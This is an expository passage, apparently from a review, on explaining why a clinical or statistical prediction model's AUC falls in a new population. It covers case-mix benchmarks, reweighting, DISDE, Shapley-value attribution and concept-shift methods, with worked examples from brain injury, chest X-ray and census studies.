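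The researchers varied the feature's standard deviation (its spread) and its true coefficient (its effect). They fitted a model to a sample from P and tested it on a sample from Q, with 40, 100 or 200 patients in each sample, and repeated this 1,000 times for every set-up. The table gives median AUCs, and the last column gives the range over the three sample sizes.

| Set-up | Spread in P and Q | Effect in P and Q | AUC in P | AUC in Q | Permutation test rejected |
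|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing changes** | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5–6% |
| **Less varied cases** | 1 and 0.75 | 3 and 3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 18–39% |
| **More varied cases, weaker effect** | 1 and 1.5 | 3 and 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1–3% |

The true linear predictor is the effect times the feature, so its spread is the effect times the feature's spread. In P, the predictor's spread is 3 × 1 = 3. When cases in Q are less varied and the effect is the same, the spread falls to 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, and the AUC falls too. When cases in Q are more varied but the effect is weaker, the spread is 2 × 1.5 = 3, as in P. Patients' true risks then have the same distribution in both populations, so the AUC is also the same.

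The model's coefficient is still wrong in that last set-up. For a patient whose feature is one unit above average, a model with the coefficient from P predicts a 95% risk, but the true risk in Q is 88%. This error does not affect the AUC because any positive coefficient ranks the patients in the same order.

Nieboer and colleagues evaluated a permutation test that other researchers had proposed for deciding whether a model can be used in a new population. The test shuffles patients between the two samples, fits a new model to the first shuffled sample and calculates its AUC in the second. Nieboer and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each test. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an AUC below the one observed in Q, so the test rejects only when the observed AUC is unusually low.

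The test almost never detected the weaker effect. It rejected the null hypothesis much more often when the effect was unchanged and only the case mix differed, and these rejections became more frequent with larger samples. Nieboer and colleagues call them incorrect, but the null hypothesis was that the populations were the same, which was false. A rejection does not, however, show that the model needs new coefficients.

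### Benchmarks for the AUC in a new population

Nieboer and colleagues recommend comparing the observed AUC with benchmarks that separate case mix from incorrect coefficients.

The simplest check is to compare the spread of the linear predictor in P and Q. We calculate the linear predictor for every patient using the coefficients from P, then divide the standard deviation in Q by the standard deviation in P. A ratio below 1 means that the patients in Q are more alike in the features the model uses. If the outcome is rare and the linear predictor is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a correct model has an AUC of about Φ(σ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, because the average linear predictor is σ² higher among positives than among negatives. The formula gives an AUC of 0.71 when σ is 0.8 and 0.80 when σ is 1.2.

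The model-based AUC, or model-based c-statistic, is the AUC we would expect in Q if the model's predicted risks were correct there. We calculate it as follows.

1. Use the model to predict a risk for each patient in Q.
2. Ignore the real outcomes, and draw an artificial outcome for each patient with that probability.
3. Calculate the AUC of the predictions against the artificial outcomes.
4. Repeat at least 100 times and average the results.

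The earlier formula for correct risks gives nearly the same answer without simulation. A difference between the AUC in P and the model-based AUC in Q reflects case mix. If the observed AUC in Q differs from the model-based AUC, the predicted risks are wrong for patients in Q. In the simulation with a weaker effect, the observed AUC of 0.92 looked unchanged, but the median model-based AUC was 0.96, so a model with correct coefficients would have done better among such varied patients.

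The refitted AUC comes from fitting new coefficients for the same features in Q. The refitted AUC minus the observed AUC is close to the transfer gap, although this difference is slightly too high if researchers fit and test the new model on the same patients. The refitted AUC is a narrower test than the model-based AUC. With a single feature, refitting can only keep or reverse the ranking of patients, so the refitted AUC in the simulation was also 0.92 and did not reveal the weaker effect.

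The model-based AUC works only if the model produces probabilities that are accurate in P. An overfitted model makes predictions that are too extreme, which inflates the model-based AUC in every population. An analyst should first check that the model-based and observed AUCs agree on held-out cases from P.

### Brain injuries and brain hemorrhages

Nieboer and colleagues applied these benchmarks to 15 datasets of patients with traumatic brain injury. They fitted a model to one trial, using age, motor response and pupil reaction to predict death within six months. The model's AUC was 0.71 in that trial and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in the other 14 studies. The table shows four of those 14 studies.

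| Study | Spread of linear predictor relative to P | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC | Refitted AUC | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SLIN** | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| **PHARMOS** | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| **HIT I** | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| **APOE** | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The AUC fell and the permutation test rejected in both SLIN and PHARMOS. In SLIN, case mix accounts for most of the drop, since even a correct model would have reached only 0.69. In PHARMOS, a correct model would have reached 0.70, so most of the drop comes from incorrect coefficients. In HIT I, the AUC was slightly higher than in the original trial, but the patients were much more varied and a refitted model would have reached 0.79. In APOE, the features were far better at separating patients who died from those who survived than the model's predicted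 risks implied.

The permutation test rejected in 4 of the 14 studies. In 8 of the other 10, Nieboer and colleagues found that incorrect coefficients had substantially affected the AUC, and they conclude that the model was not transportable to these settings. That conclusion is too strong if the only goal is to rank patients. In five of the eight, the observed AUC was higher than the model-based AUC, and refitting would have raised it by at most 0.02. The predicted risks were wrong, but the model ranked patients nearly as well as a refitted one would have. Some of the differences are also small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

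The model-based AUC already takes the new patients' case mix into account, so the difference between it and the observed AUC shows how much causes other than case mix matter. Researchers can easily mistake this difference for the effect of case mix. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) used data on 11,931 patients with a type of brain hemorrhage, holding out each of 14 studies in turn and testing a model fitted to the other 13. The AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 in the full data after a correction for overfitting. They attribute the difference between the observed and model-based AUCs to case mix.

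The two interpretations lead to opposite conclusions about two of the trials. In IMASH, the observed AUC was 0.52 and the model-based AUC was 0.78. De Winkel and colleagues attribute the low AUC to case mix, but a correct model would have had an AUC of about 0.78 with these patients. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate, was 0.10, so the model's predictions had almost no relationship to the outcomes. IMASH had no data on the size or location of patients' aneurysms, and the researchers used estimates instead, which may explain part of the failure.

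The observed AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.71 in IHAST. Case mix is enough to explain the whole drop, because the model-based AUC was even lower, at 0.68. All 1,000 patients in IHAST arrived in good clinical condition, so one of the model's main predictors was the same for everyone. De Winkel and colleagues attribute the drop to miscalibration instead.

De Winkel and colleagues also fitted membership models, which predict which population a case comes from. The AUCs of these models ranged from 0.62 to 0.93, where 0.5 means that the model can't distinguish the populations and a value near 1 means that they are very different. In the trial with the value of 0.93, the hemorrhage model still had an AUC of 0.75, so a large difference between populations doesn't necessarily make a model fail, although that trial had only 60 patients. The membership models used the outcome as well as the features, so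 a high value could reflect a different case mix, a changed relationship or both. A membership model that uses only the features measures case mix alone.

### Dividing the drop by reweighting

The model-based AUC relies on the model's own predicted risks. Reweighting instead uses real outcomes from P and makes P's cases resemble Q's. Each case in P gets an importance weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how common its features are in Q relative to P. The reweighted AUC is

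AUC(P→Q) = Σ wᵢwⱼ × [1 if sᵢ > sⱼ; ½ if sᵢ = sⱼ; 0 otherwise] / Σ wᵢwⱼ,

where i runs over the positives in P, j runs over the negatives in P, and s is the score. We can then divide the performance drop into two parts:

AUC(P) − AUC(Q) = [AUC(P) − AUC(P→Q)] + [AUC(P→Q) − AUC(Q)].

The first part is due to case mix. The second part remains after reweighting, and we interpret it as the effect of a changed relationship.

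Now suppose the risks in Q are 15% at age 50, 30% at 65 and 45% at 80, so age matters less than in P. The AUC in Q is then 0.614. The weights for P's patients are 200/400 = 0.5 at age 50, 600/200 = 3 at age 65, and 0.5 at age 80. The reweighted AUC is 0.652, which is what the AUC in Q would be if the risks had not changed. Of the total drop of 0.115 from P to Q, case mix accounts for 0.077 and the changed relationship for 0.038.

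With many features, we can't count how many patients have each combination, so we estimate the weights with a membership model that uses only the features. If the model gives a case a probability m of coming from Q, that case's weight is proportional to m/(1 − m). The constant of proportionality depends on the sizes of the two samples, but it cancels out in the formula for the reweighted AUC.

Reweighting needs overlap too, but only in one direction. P must contain every combination of features that occurs in Q. If Q included 90-year-olds and P did not, reweighting P's patients could not show how well the model should rank the 90-year-olds.

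*Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* proposes this kind of weighting to compare a medical model's performance across several studies. In *Propensity-based standardization methods for prediction model research*, Debray reports that for models with two or more predictors, case mix no longer explained the differences between studies.

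Banks face a similar problem when a credit score becomes worse at separating borrowers who repay from those who default. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (Wang, 2026) measures this separation with the KS distance between the two groups' scores instead of the AUC. The procedure first checks that the decline is larger than chance would explain. It then reweights the older data to match the current mix of loan products. If a large decline remains, it also reweights the older data to match the current borrowers' features. Wang attributes any remaining decline to deterioration of the model.

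This kind of conclusion can be wrong when prevalence changes. Suppose a warning flag marks 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in both populations, but prevalence is 50% in P and 10% in Q. The AUC is 0.80 in both. If we reweight P to match the share of flagged cases in Q, its AUC falls to 0.752. Dividing the AUC difference this way attributes a loss of 0.048 to case mix and an equal gain to a changed relationship, although only prevalence has changed. The arithmetic is right because prevalence changes the risk among flagged cases, but neither number indicates a problem with the flag. An analyst who suspects label shift should compare the features within each outcome before using this method.

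### Comparing the populations where they overlap

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid extreme weights by comparing P and Q on a shared distribution, S, that favors features common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are how common features x are in P and Q, then

s(x) is proportional to p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

With equal samples from P and Q, we can create S by weighting each case by the probability that a case with its features came from the other population. A case whose features occur only in P gets a weight of zero. The weights can't exceed 1 before rescaling, whereas q(x)/p(x) has no upper limit.

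Their method, DISDE, divides the increase in a model's average loss, such as its error rate, into three terms.

| Term | What changes | What stays fixed | Possible response if it is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P to S** | Features move from P's mix to the shared mix | P's relationship | Reweight the existing training data |
| **Relationship** | P's relationship becomes Q's | The shared mix | Collect outcomes in Q or add features |
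| **S to Q** | Features move from the shared mix to Q's mix | Q's relationship | Collect cases of the kinds that are rare in P |

Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in the relationship between the features and employment. The researchers had deliberately created this change by leaving out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they trained a new model that included education, still using only West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

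Two further experiments show why it helps to separate the first and last terms. In one, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. Most of the loss was in the S-to-Q term, since the training data included no older people. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the other experiment, young people were merely overrepresented in the training data. The P-to-S term was larger this time, and reweighting the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

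DISDE needs a loss that we can calculate for one case at a time, so it can't divide the AUC directly. An error rate works because each prediction is right or wrong regardless of who else is in the sample. But a patient's contribution to the AUC depends on the patients we compare them with. A positive patient aged 65 ranks above most negatives in a young population and below most in an old one.

We solve this by treating pairs of cases as the units. We draw two cases independently from the same population and keep the pair if the first is positive and the second is negative. The loss is 1 if the model ranks them in the wrong order, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise. Because the cases are independent, the weight of a pair is the product of the two cases' weights. The average loss over the pairs we keep is 1 − AUC, so we can calculate an AUC at each step and take the differences.

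In the age example, S consists of 32% patients aged 50, 36% aged 65 and 32% aged 80.

| Ages | Risks | AUC | Loss from previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | P | 0.729 | |
| **S** | P | 0.707 | 0.022 |
| **S** | Q | 0.655 | 0.052 |
| **Q** | Q | 0.614 | 0.041 |

The changed relationship now accounts for 0.052 of the drop instead of 0.038. Both figures are correct. They differ because the risks changed only for patients aged 50 and 80, who make up 64% of S but 40% of Q, so the change lowers the AUC more in S. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice of shared distribution, but the share of any drop attributed to a changed relationship still depends on the mix of cases used to measure it.

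DISDE can also explain why an attempt to fix a model failed. Cai and colleagues used it to examine a neural network that classifies land use in satellite images. The network had been trained to make its internal features look alike in old and new images. This training reduced the performance loss from shifts in those features but increased the loss from a changed relationship between the features and the correct label, so the network did no better on new images than one trained normally.

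### Estimating the AUC in Q with few or no outcomes

We can calculate the reweighted AUC before we know any outcomes in Q, because the only data it uses from Q are features. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) studies how to assess a model without outcomes from the target population, and *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model* (Li, Gatsonis and colleagues) does so for the AUC. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives three ways to estimate it.

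- **Weighting** uses the outcomes in P with importance weights, as above.
- **Outcome modeling** fits a separate model of the risk given the features in P, applies it to the cases in Q, and uses the predicted risks in place of outcomes. The model-based AUC is the special case in which the model under test also supplies these risks.
- **Doubly robust estimation** starts with the outcome model's estimate and uses weighted cases from P to correct its errors. In large samples, the result is right if either the weights or the outcome model is right.

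*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends these methods to more realistic data, in which a few cases are labeled and many are not. The method starts with the weighted AUC of the labeled cases. It then uses any available prediction model to guess every case's outcome, and calculates the AUC against these guesses twice, once with the weighted labeled cases and once with all the cases weighted to represent Q. If the labeled cases give the lower AUC, they are probably harder than average by chance, so the method adjusts the original estimate upwards. In large samples, this adjustment never makes the estimate less precise, even if the guesses are poor.

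*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) covers models trained on cheap substitute labels, such as those from an automated annotator. The method combines a small sample with verified outcomes, a larger one with substitute labels, and an unlabeled sample from Q. The two labeled samples may differ from Q in different ways, so each gets its own weights. The method gives a confidence interval for the AUC in Q against the verified outcome, without requiring any verified outcomes from Q.

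Sometimes outcomes are missing in P as well. In Miller and colleagues' study of heart attack scores, for example, only patients whom a doctor chose to test had a known troponin result. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) then estimates a model's average loss by weighting each case by the product of two factors. The first makes P's features match Q's, and the second is the inverse of the probability that the case's outcome was recorded. The second factor makes a patient with a one in five chance of being tested count five times as much as one who was certain to be tested.

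All of these estimates assume that only the case mix has changed and that the outcome depends on the features in the same way in Q, so they can't reveal a changed relationship. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and colleagues) points out that this assumption can't be tested without outcomes from Q, and proposes checking how much the estimate would change if the assumption failed. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) estimates the AUC under a different assumption about how the populations differ, but checking that assumption also requires outcomes from Q.

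A hospital can still use such an estimate to plan a study. Suppose the AUC is 0.80 in P and the estimate for Q is 0.70. If a later sample from Q with known outcomes gives an AUC of 0.70, the drop from 0.80 is no sign of a changed relationship. An AUC of 0.60 would suggest that the relationship has changed, if the sample is large enough.

### Separating the two kinds of shift with classifiers

Once some outcomes from Q are available, an analyst can also look for a changed relationship without using the AUC. The conditional two-sample tests described earlier give a p-value for such a change. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) measures its size with two membership models. One predicts a case's population from its features, and the other uses both the features and the outcome. If the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both populations,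 adding the outcome doesn't help predict the population, so the two models should perform equally well.

Oda scores each membership model by its cross-entropy on held-out cases, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the true population). With equal samples from both populations, a model that learns nothing scores ln 2, or 0.693. The measures of the two kinds of shift are

covariate shift = 0.693 − (cross-entropy with features only)

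changed relationship = (cross-entropy with features only) − (cross-entropy with features and outcome).

Oda tested the measure on 202 pairs of datasets with known shifts, and it distinguished changed relationships from covariate shift perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. A more common approach is to train a model on each dataset, swap the models and see how much worse they do, which is much like measuring the transfer gap in both directions. It had an AUC of about 0.8. In a simulation where the relationship never changed, the loss from swapping models rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two sets of features moved apart, because each model had to predict cases unlike any in its training data. Oda's measure stayed within 0.002 of zero. A transfer gap therefore does not prove that the relationship has changed either.

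The two measures can't add up to more than 0.693. If the features alone nearly determine which population a case comes from, the second measure must be close to zero, even if the relationship is completely different. Oda therefore treats a small second measure as inconclusive when the covariate shift is large. Estimates also shrank towards zero as Oda added irrelevant features, though more data or a better classifier made them shrink less.

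These measures don't show how much each kind of shift lowers performance. In the age example, covariate shift is about 0.086 and the changed relationship only about 0.001, yet the changed relationship causes at least a third of the drop in AUC. A change of a few percentage points in risk is weak evidence of which hospital a patient came from, but it affects many of the comparisons that make up the AUC. Oda's method is better for identifying the kind of shift, while reweighting is better for estimating how much it lowers the AUC.

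### Weak overlap and unstable weights

Importance weights become unstable when cases that are common in Q are rare in P. If 1% of P's patients but 30% of Q's are over 85, each of those patients in P gets a weight of 30, and one unusual outcome among them can change the result. The AUC makes this worse because it compares pairs of patients and multiplies their weights, so a pair of patients over 85 has a weight of 900.

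A useful check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. In the age example, the weights of 0.5 and 3 reduce P's 1,000 patients to an effective 500, and its 300 positives to an effective 150. Weighting P to match the shared distribution S would leave an effective sample size of about 860. But S gives little weight to the cases in Q that are least like those in P, and the hospital may be most worried about these cases.

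The weights are also estimates. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that a reweighted AUC can be poor if the model used to estimate the weights is wrong. The part of the drop that we attribute to a changed relationship is whatever reweighting doesn't explain, so it includes any error caused by the weights. An analyst should check that the weighted cases from P have the same average features as the cases in Q, and should re-estimate the weights in every bootstrap sample so that the confidence interval reflects the uncertainty in the weights.

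Analysts sometimes limit the largest weights. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (2025) simulated training on weighted data when patients' ages only partly overlapped. With unlimited weights, the apparent sample size was too large and the standard errors were too small, as can happen if software treats a patient with a weight of 3 as three patients. Limiting the weights makes them less variable, but the weighted cases then no longer match Q exactly, so part of the case-mix effect may look like a changed relationship.

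### Features that nobody measured

Even perfect weights can only balance the features in the data. Suppose that at a given age, 30% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers develop a disease at both hospitals. If half of P's patients smoke but only a tenth of Q's do, the risk at that age is 20% at P and 12% at Q. The relationship between age and disease will seem to have changed unless the analyst has data on smoking, which would show that only the case mix differs. The West Virginia model failed in Maryland for the same reason, with education as the missing feature.

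Differences in measurement can have a similar effect. Riley and colleagues note that hospitals may measure a biomarker with different equipment, at a different time or with a different cutoff. The recorded numbers could relate differently to the outcome even if the biology is the same. Retraining on local data may improve the predictions, but recording the missing feature or standardizing the measurement could fix the model for other hospitals too.

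## Which features account for the gap?

Dividing a drop in AUC between case mix and a changed relationship between the features and the outcome doesn't show which features are involved. If most of the drop comes from a change in how doctors record one diagnosis, a hospital may be able to correct the records instead of retraining the model. Several methods assign shares of the gap to individual features, but they define a share differently, so they can give different results for the same gap.

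### Simple rankings

The easiest approach is to rank features by how much their distributions differ between P and Q. This ignores the model, and a feature can shift a lot without affecting performance if the model gives it little weight. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, examined a hospital model whose accuracy fell 17 percentage points on a new group of patients. Nearly every feature had shifted significantly, so the ranking did little to narrow down the cause.

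Counting only shifts in features that are important to the model also misleads when the model is robust to the particular shift, as Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) warn in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*. Suppose a model uses a patient's lactate level only to check whether it is above 2. If the average among patients above 2 rises from 5 to 7, an important feature has shifted a lot, but every prediction stays the same.

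Another approach is to drop one feature, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. But retraining produces a different model, which may rely more on the remaining features. Suppose the gap is 0.10, and a diagnosis and the prescription that usually accompanies it have both become less reliable in Q. If we drop the diagnosis, the new model relies on the prescription and the gap is still 0.10. The same happens if we drop the prescription. Each feature seems to contribute nothing to the gap, even if dropping both would reduce it to 0.02.

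Dropping a feature can also shrink the gap just by making the model worse in P. If the AUC in P falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and the AUC in Q stays at 0.70, the gap halves, but patients in Q get no benefit.

### Averaging over the order of changes

Most newer methods keep the model fixed and change parts of the population instead. Suppose P and Q differ in two ways, A and B. The AUC is 0.80 with neither change, 0.76 with A only, 0.78 with B only and 0.70 with both. The drop in AUC attributed to each change depends on which one is made first.

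| Order | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| **A, then B** | 0.76 − 0.80 = −0.04 | 0.70 − 0.76 = −0.06 |
| **B, then A** | 0.70 − 0.78 = −0.08 | 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02 |
| **Average** | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The averages are the Shapley values of the two changes. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The values always add up to the total difference, here −0.10, and a change that never affects the AUC gets a value of zero. A alone would lower the AUC by 0.04, and B alone would lower it by 0.02. Together they lower it by 0.10, which is 0.04 more than the sum of their separate effects, and each Shapley value includes half of this extra loss.

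The gain from reversing one change can differ from that change's Shapley value. If the hospital reverses A and leaves B as it is, the AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.78, a gain of 0.08, while A's Shapley value is 0.06. Reversing B alone raises the AUC by 0.06, while B's Shapley value is 0.04. An analyst choosing one repair should compare these gains directly.

With n changes, the exact calculation needs the AUC under 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a million for 20 changes, so analysts usually average over a random sample of orders. The harder problem is that no real population has A without B, so we have to estimate the AUC for that combination. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate it.

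### Chest X-rays from three hospitals

In *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2021) applied Shapley values directly to drops in AUC. They trained neural networks to detect pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. To estimate the effect of a factor such as sex, they resampled images from the outside hospital until the factor had the same distribution as at the training hospital, and measured how much the AUC recovered. They repeated this for different sets of factors and averaged each factor's effect over the possible orders of adding the factors.

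The NIH model had an AUC of 0.884 at the NIH, 0.737 at Beth Israel and 0.749 at Stanford. The table shows how much of each drop was attributed to each factor.

| Factor | NIH model at Beth Israel | NIH model at Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| **Image view (front or side)** | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| **Other conditions in the image** | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| **Age, sex and image size** | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| **Unexplained** | 0.059 | 0.094 |
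| **Total drop** | 0.147 | 0.135 |

The factors explained 60% of the drop at Beth Israel, but only 27% on average across all six pairs of hospitals. They explained almost none of the drop between Stanford and Beth Israel in either direction. The unexplained part includes any changed relationship, factors that the hospitals did not record and differences in how they labeled images. Wu and colleagues cite an informal estimate that up to 15% of Beth Israel's labels may be noisy.

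The share attributed to image view more likely arises because the NIH model had not learned to read the mix of views at Beth Israel than because some views are inherently harder to read. A model trained at Beth Israel reached an AUC of 0.895 there, so the transfer gap was 0.158, larger than the performance drop. Training on more of those views might therefore help.

### Attribution with a causal graph

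Resampling to match one factor also changes every feature related to it. If we match age, the number of diagnoses changes too, because older patients have more of them. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, deal with this by requiring a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. In a graph where age affects blood pressure and both affect the risk of death, the joint distribution is

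P(age) × P(blood pressure | age) × P(death | age, blood pressure).

Each factor in this product is a mechanism that can shift. Shifting P(age) makes patients older and changes their blood pressures accordingly. Shifting P(blood pressure | age) changes blood pressure among patients of the same age.

1. Choose a set of mechanisms to change from their form in P to their form in Q.
2. Give each case in P an importance weight that makes P resemble a population with only those changes. The weight is the product of one ratio per changed mechanism.
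3. Calculate the model's average loss on the weighted cases.
4. Repeat for every set of mechanisms, and compute the Shapley values.

The ratios come from membership models like those in the previous section. The ratio for blood pressure given age is the odds of Q from a model that uses both features, divided by the odds of Q from a model that uses only age. As with other importance weights, these ratios require P to contain the kinds of cases that occur in Q.

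Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts death in intensive care. They deliberately removed older patients from the training data, which came from four hospitals in the Midwestern United States, and tested the model on 250 patients from four Southern hospitals. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, rose by 0.0366 in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to age.

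They then added older Midwestern patients to the training data and retrained the model. Its score in the South improved by 10.8%, and the loss from moving the model there shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients, with or without the original data. The experiment is good evidence that the method can identify a large shift that researchers created themselves, but weaker evidence about the other mechanisms, because their true contributions are unknown.

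*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a similar method for models that outline structures in medical images. The method can estimate, for example, how performance would change if the annotation protocol changed but the scanner settings did not.

### Why the loss alone cannot identify the cause

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which opposite causal directions produce the same change in loss. Suppose a model predicts disease severity, y, as φ times the level of a blood marker, x. In one scenario, the disease raises the marker, so x equals y plus random noise, and y has mean μ. In the other, the marker causes the disease, so y equals x plus noise, and x has mean μ. The causal variable and the noise both have variance 1.

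The prediction error y − φx equals (1 − φ)y minus φ times the noise in the first scenario, and (1 − φ)x plus the noise in the second. If μ changes from μ₁ in P to μ₂ in Q, the average squared error therefore changes by the same amount in both:

(1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²).

The whole change should be attributed to the distribution of disease severity in the first scenario and to the distribution of the marker in the second.

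Having the full data doesn't solve the problem, because we can split the same data in either direction. In the first scenario, with φ at 0.5, raising μ from 0 to 1 raises the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.75. If we split the data into P(y) × P(x|y), only P(y) has changed, so it accounts for the whole increase of 0.25. If we split the data into P(x) × P(y|x), both parts have changed, and the average severity is 0.5 higher at every marker level. Changing P(x) alone leaves the error at 0.50, so the change in P(y|x) accounts for the whole increase.

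Both splits fit the data perfectly, but one attributes the entire loss to sicker patients and the other to a change in what the marker means. An analyst might prefer the first because it needs only one change. That is a reasonable assumption about how populations differ, but the data can't prove it.

A correct causal graph settles the direction. Decker and colleagues object that complete knowledge of the causal mechanisms is infeasible in practice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong graph can spread the loss over mechanisms that didn't change.

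### Attribution without a causal graph

Feng and colleagues' method requires less causal knowledge. The analyst divides the features into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and the rest, such as diagnoses. The method then changes P into Q in three steps and records the change in average loss at each step.

| Step | What changes | What the term measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | The distribution of baseline variables | Different demographics |
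| **Other features** | The other features, given the baseline variables | Different diagnoses among demographically similar patients |
| **Outcome** | The outcome, given all the features | A changed relationship |

The steps always occur in this order, so the three terms add up to the total without averaging over orders. The next stage divides the second and third terms among individual features. Feng and colleagues measure how well a feature's shift would reproduce the *pattern* of losses across different kinds of patients, rather than how much average loss it would cause.

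Here is an invented example with three age groups of equal size. The second column shows the increase in error rate when all the diagnoses shift, and each later column shows the increase when only one diagnosis shifts.

| Age group | All diagnoses shift | Only diagnosis A shifts | Only diagnosis B shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 50** | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| **50 to 70** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
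| **Over 70** | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Both single shifts raise the average error rate by 0.10, the same as the full shift, so a method that looks only at averages could not tell them apart. The share of variation that a shift explains is

1 − Σ(change from this shift − full change)² / Σ(full change)².

This share is 98% for A and 70% for B. The two shares overlap, so Feng and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the credit. A gets 98% if it comes first and the remaining 30% if it comes second, for an average of 64%, which leaves 36% for B.

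The method replaces the causal graph with assumptions about what a shift in one feature would look like. For the second term, it assumes that the chosen features shift first and that the others still depend on them as they did in P. For the third, it assumes that the new risk depends on the old risk, the baseline variables and the chosen features. This is like recalibrating the model separately for patients with and without a given diagnosis. These assumptions can be wrong, but the method gives little credit to a shift that fits the data poorly.

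In one simulation, only feature Z₁ shifted directly, and Z₂ changed because it depended on Z₁. Feng and colleagues' method correctly ranked Z₁ first, while three alternatives, including one based on Wu and colleagues' approach, ranked Z₂ first. In a second simulation, the outcome's dependence on several features changed, and each of the five methods ranked the features in a different order. Z₂'s coefficient changed the most, from 2 to 0.8, but the change in Z₁'s coefficient from 0.4 to −0.4 explained more of the change in the model's accuracy. Updating the model with only the top-ranked feature gave 80% accuracy with Feng and colleagues' method and 75% to 78% with the others. With the top three features, the methods' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

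The method also gives confidence intervals, which matter because an analyst often has few labeled cases from Q. According to Feng and colleagues' comparison of earlier methods, the methods of Zhang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues do not provide them.

### Hospital readmission and health insurance

The hospital model predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days. Feng and colleagues trained it on general patients and applied it to patients with heart failure, using 3,750 cases from each group. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because the features were distributed differently in the two groups. Two diagnoses seemed to matter most: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. This is plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too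 wide to show which diagnosis mattered more.

The researchers also trained a neural network on survey data from Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. This time a changed relationship was the main cause, and income contributed significantly more than any other feature. They suggest that the same income may mean something different in each state because living costs differ. Eligibility rules for public insurance may also differ, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

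A model's average performance across a population can hide a subgroup for which the model has become much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a method that looks for such subgroups and suggests changes to the model that would help them without substantially affecting everyone else.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) replaces the graph with the assumption that a small set of features generated the whole shift. To find that set, it reweights P to match Q on different subsets of features.

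### Finding features whose link to the outcome changed

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look only for changes in the relationship between features and outcome. Their method, SGShift, keeps the model from P and adds the smallest correction that makes it fit Q:

log-odds in Q = log-odds from P's model + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₖxₖ.

The fitting procedure penalizes the total size of the coefficients δ, so most of them become exactly zero. A nonzero coefficient suggests that the feature's link to the outcome has changed. If P's model gives a patient with some diagnosis a 50% risk and the coefficient for that diagnosis is −1, the corrected risk is 27%. Learning a small correction takes less data from Q than training a second model and comparing it with P's.

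The penalty alone can still select features by chance. A version called SGShift-K adds a synthetic "knockoff" copy of every feature, which has the same correlations with the other features but gives no extra information about the outcome. SGShift-K selects a real feature only if that feature is clearly more useful than its knockoff. Under certain assumptions, this limits the expected share of false selections. Another version, SGShift-A, also fits a correction shared by both populations, so that errors P's model already made on P aren't mistaken for changes in Q.

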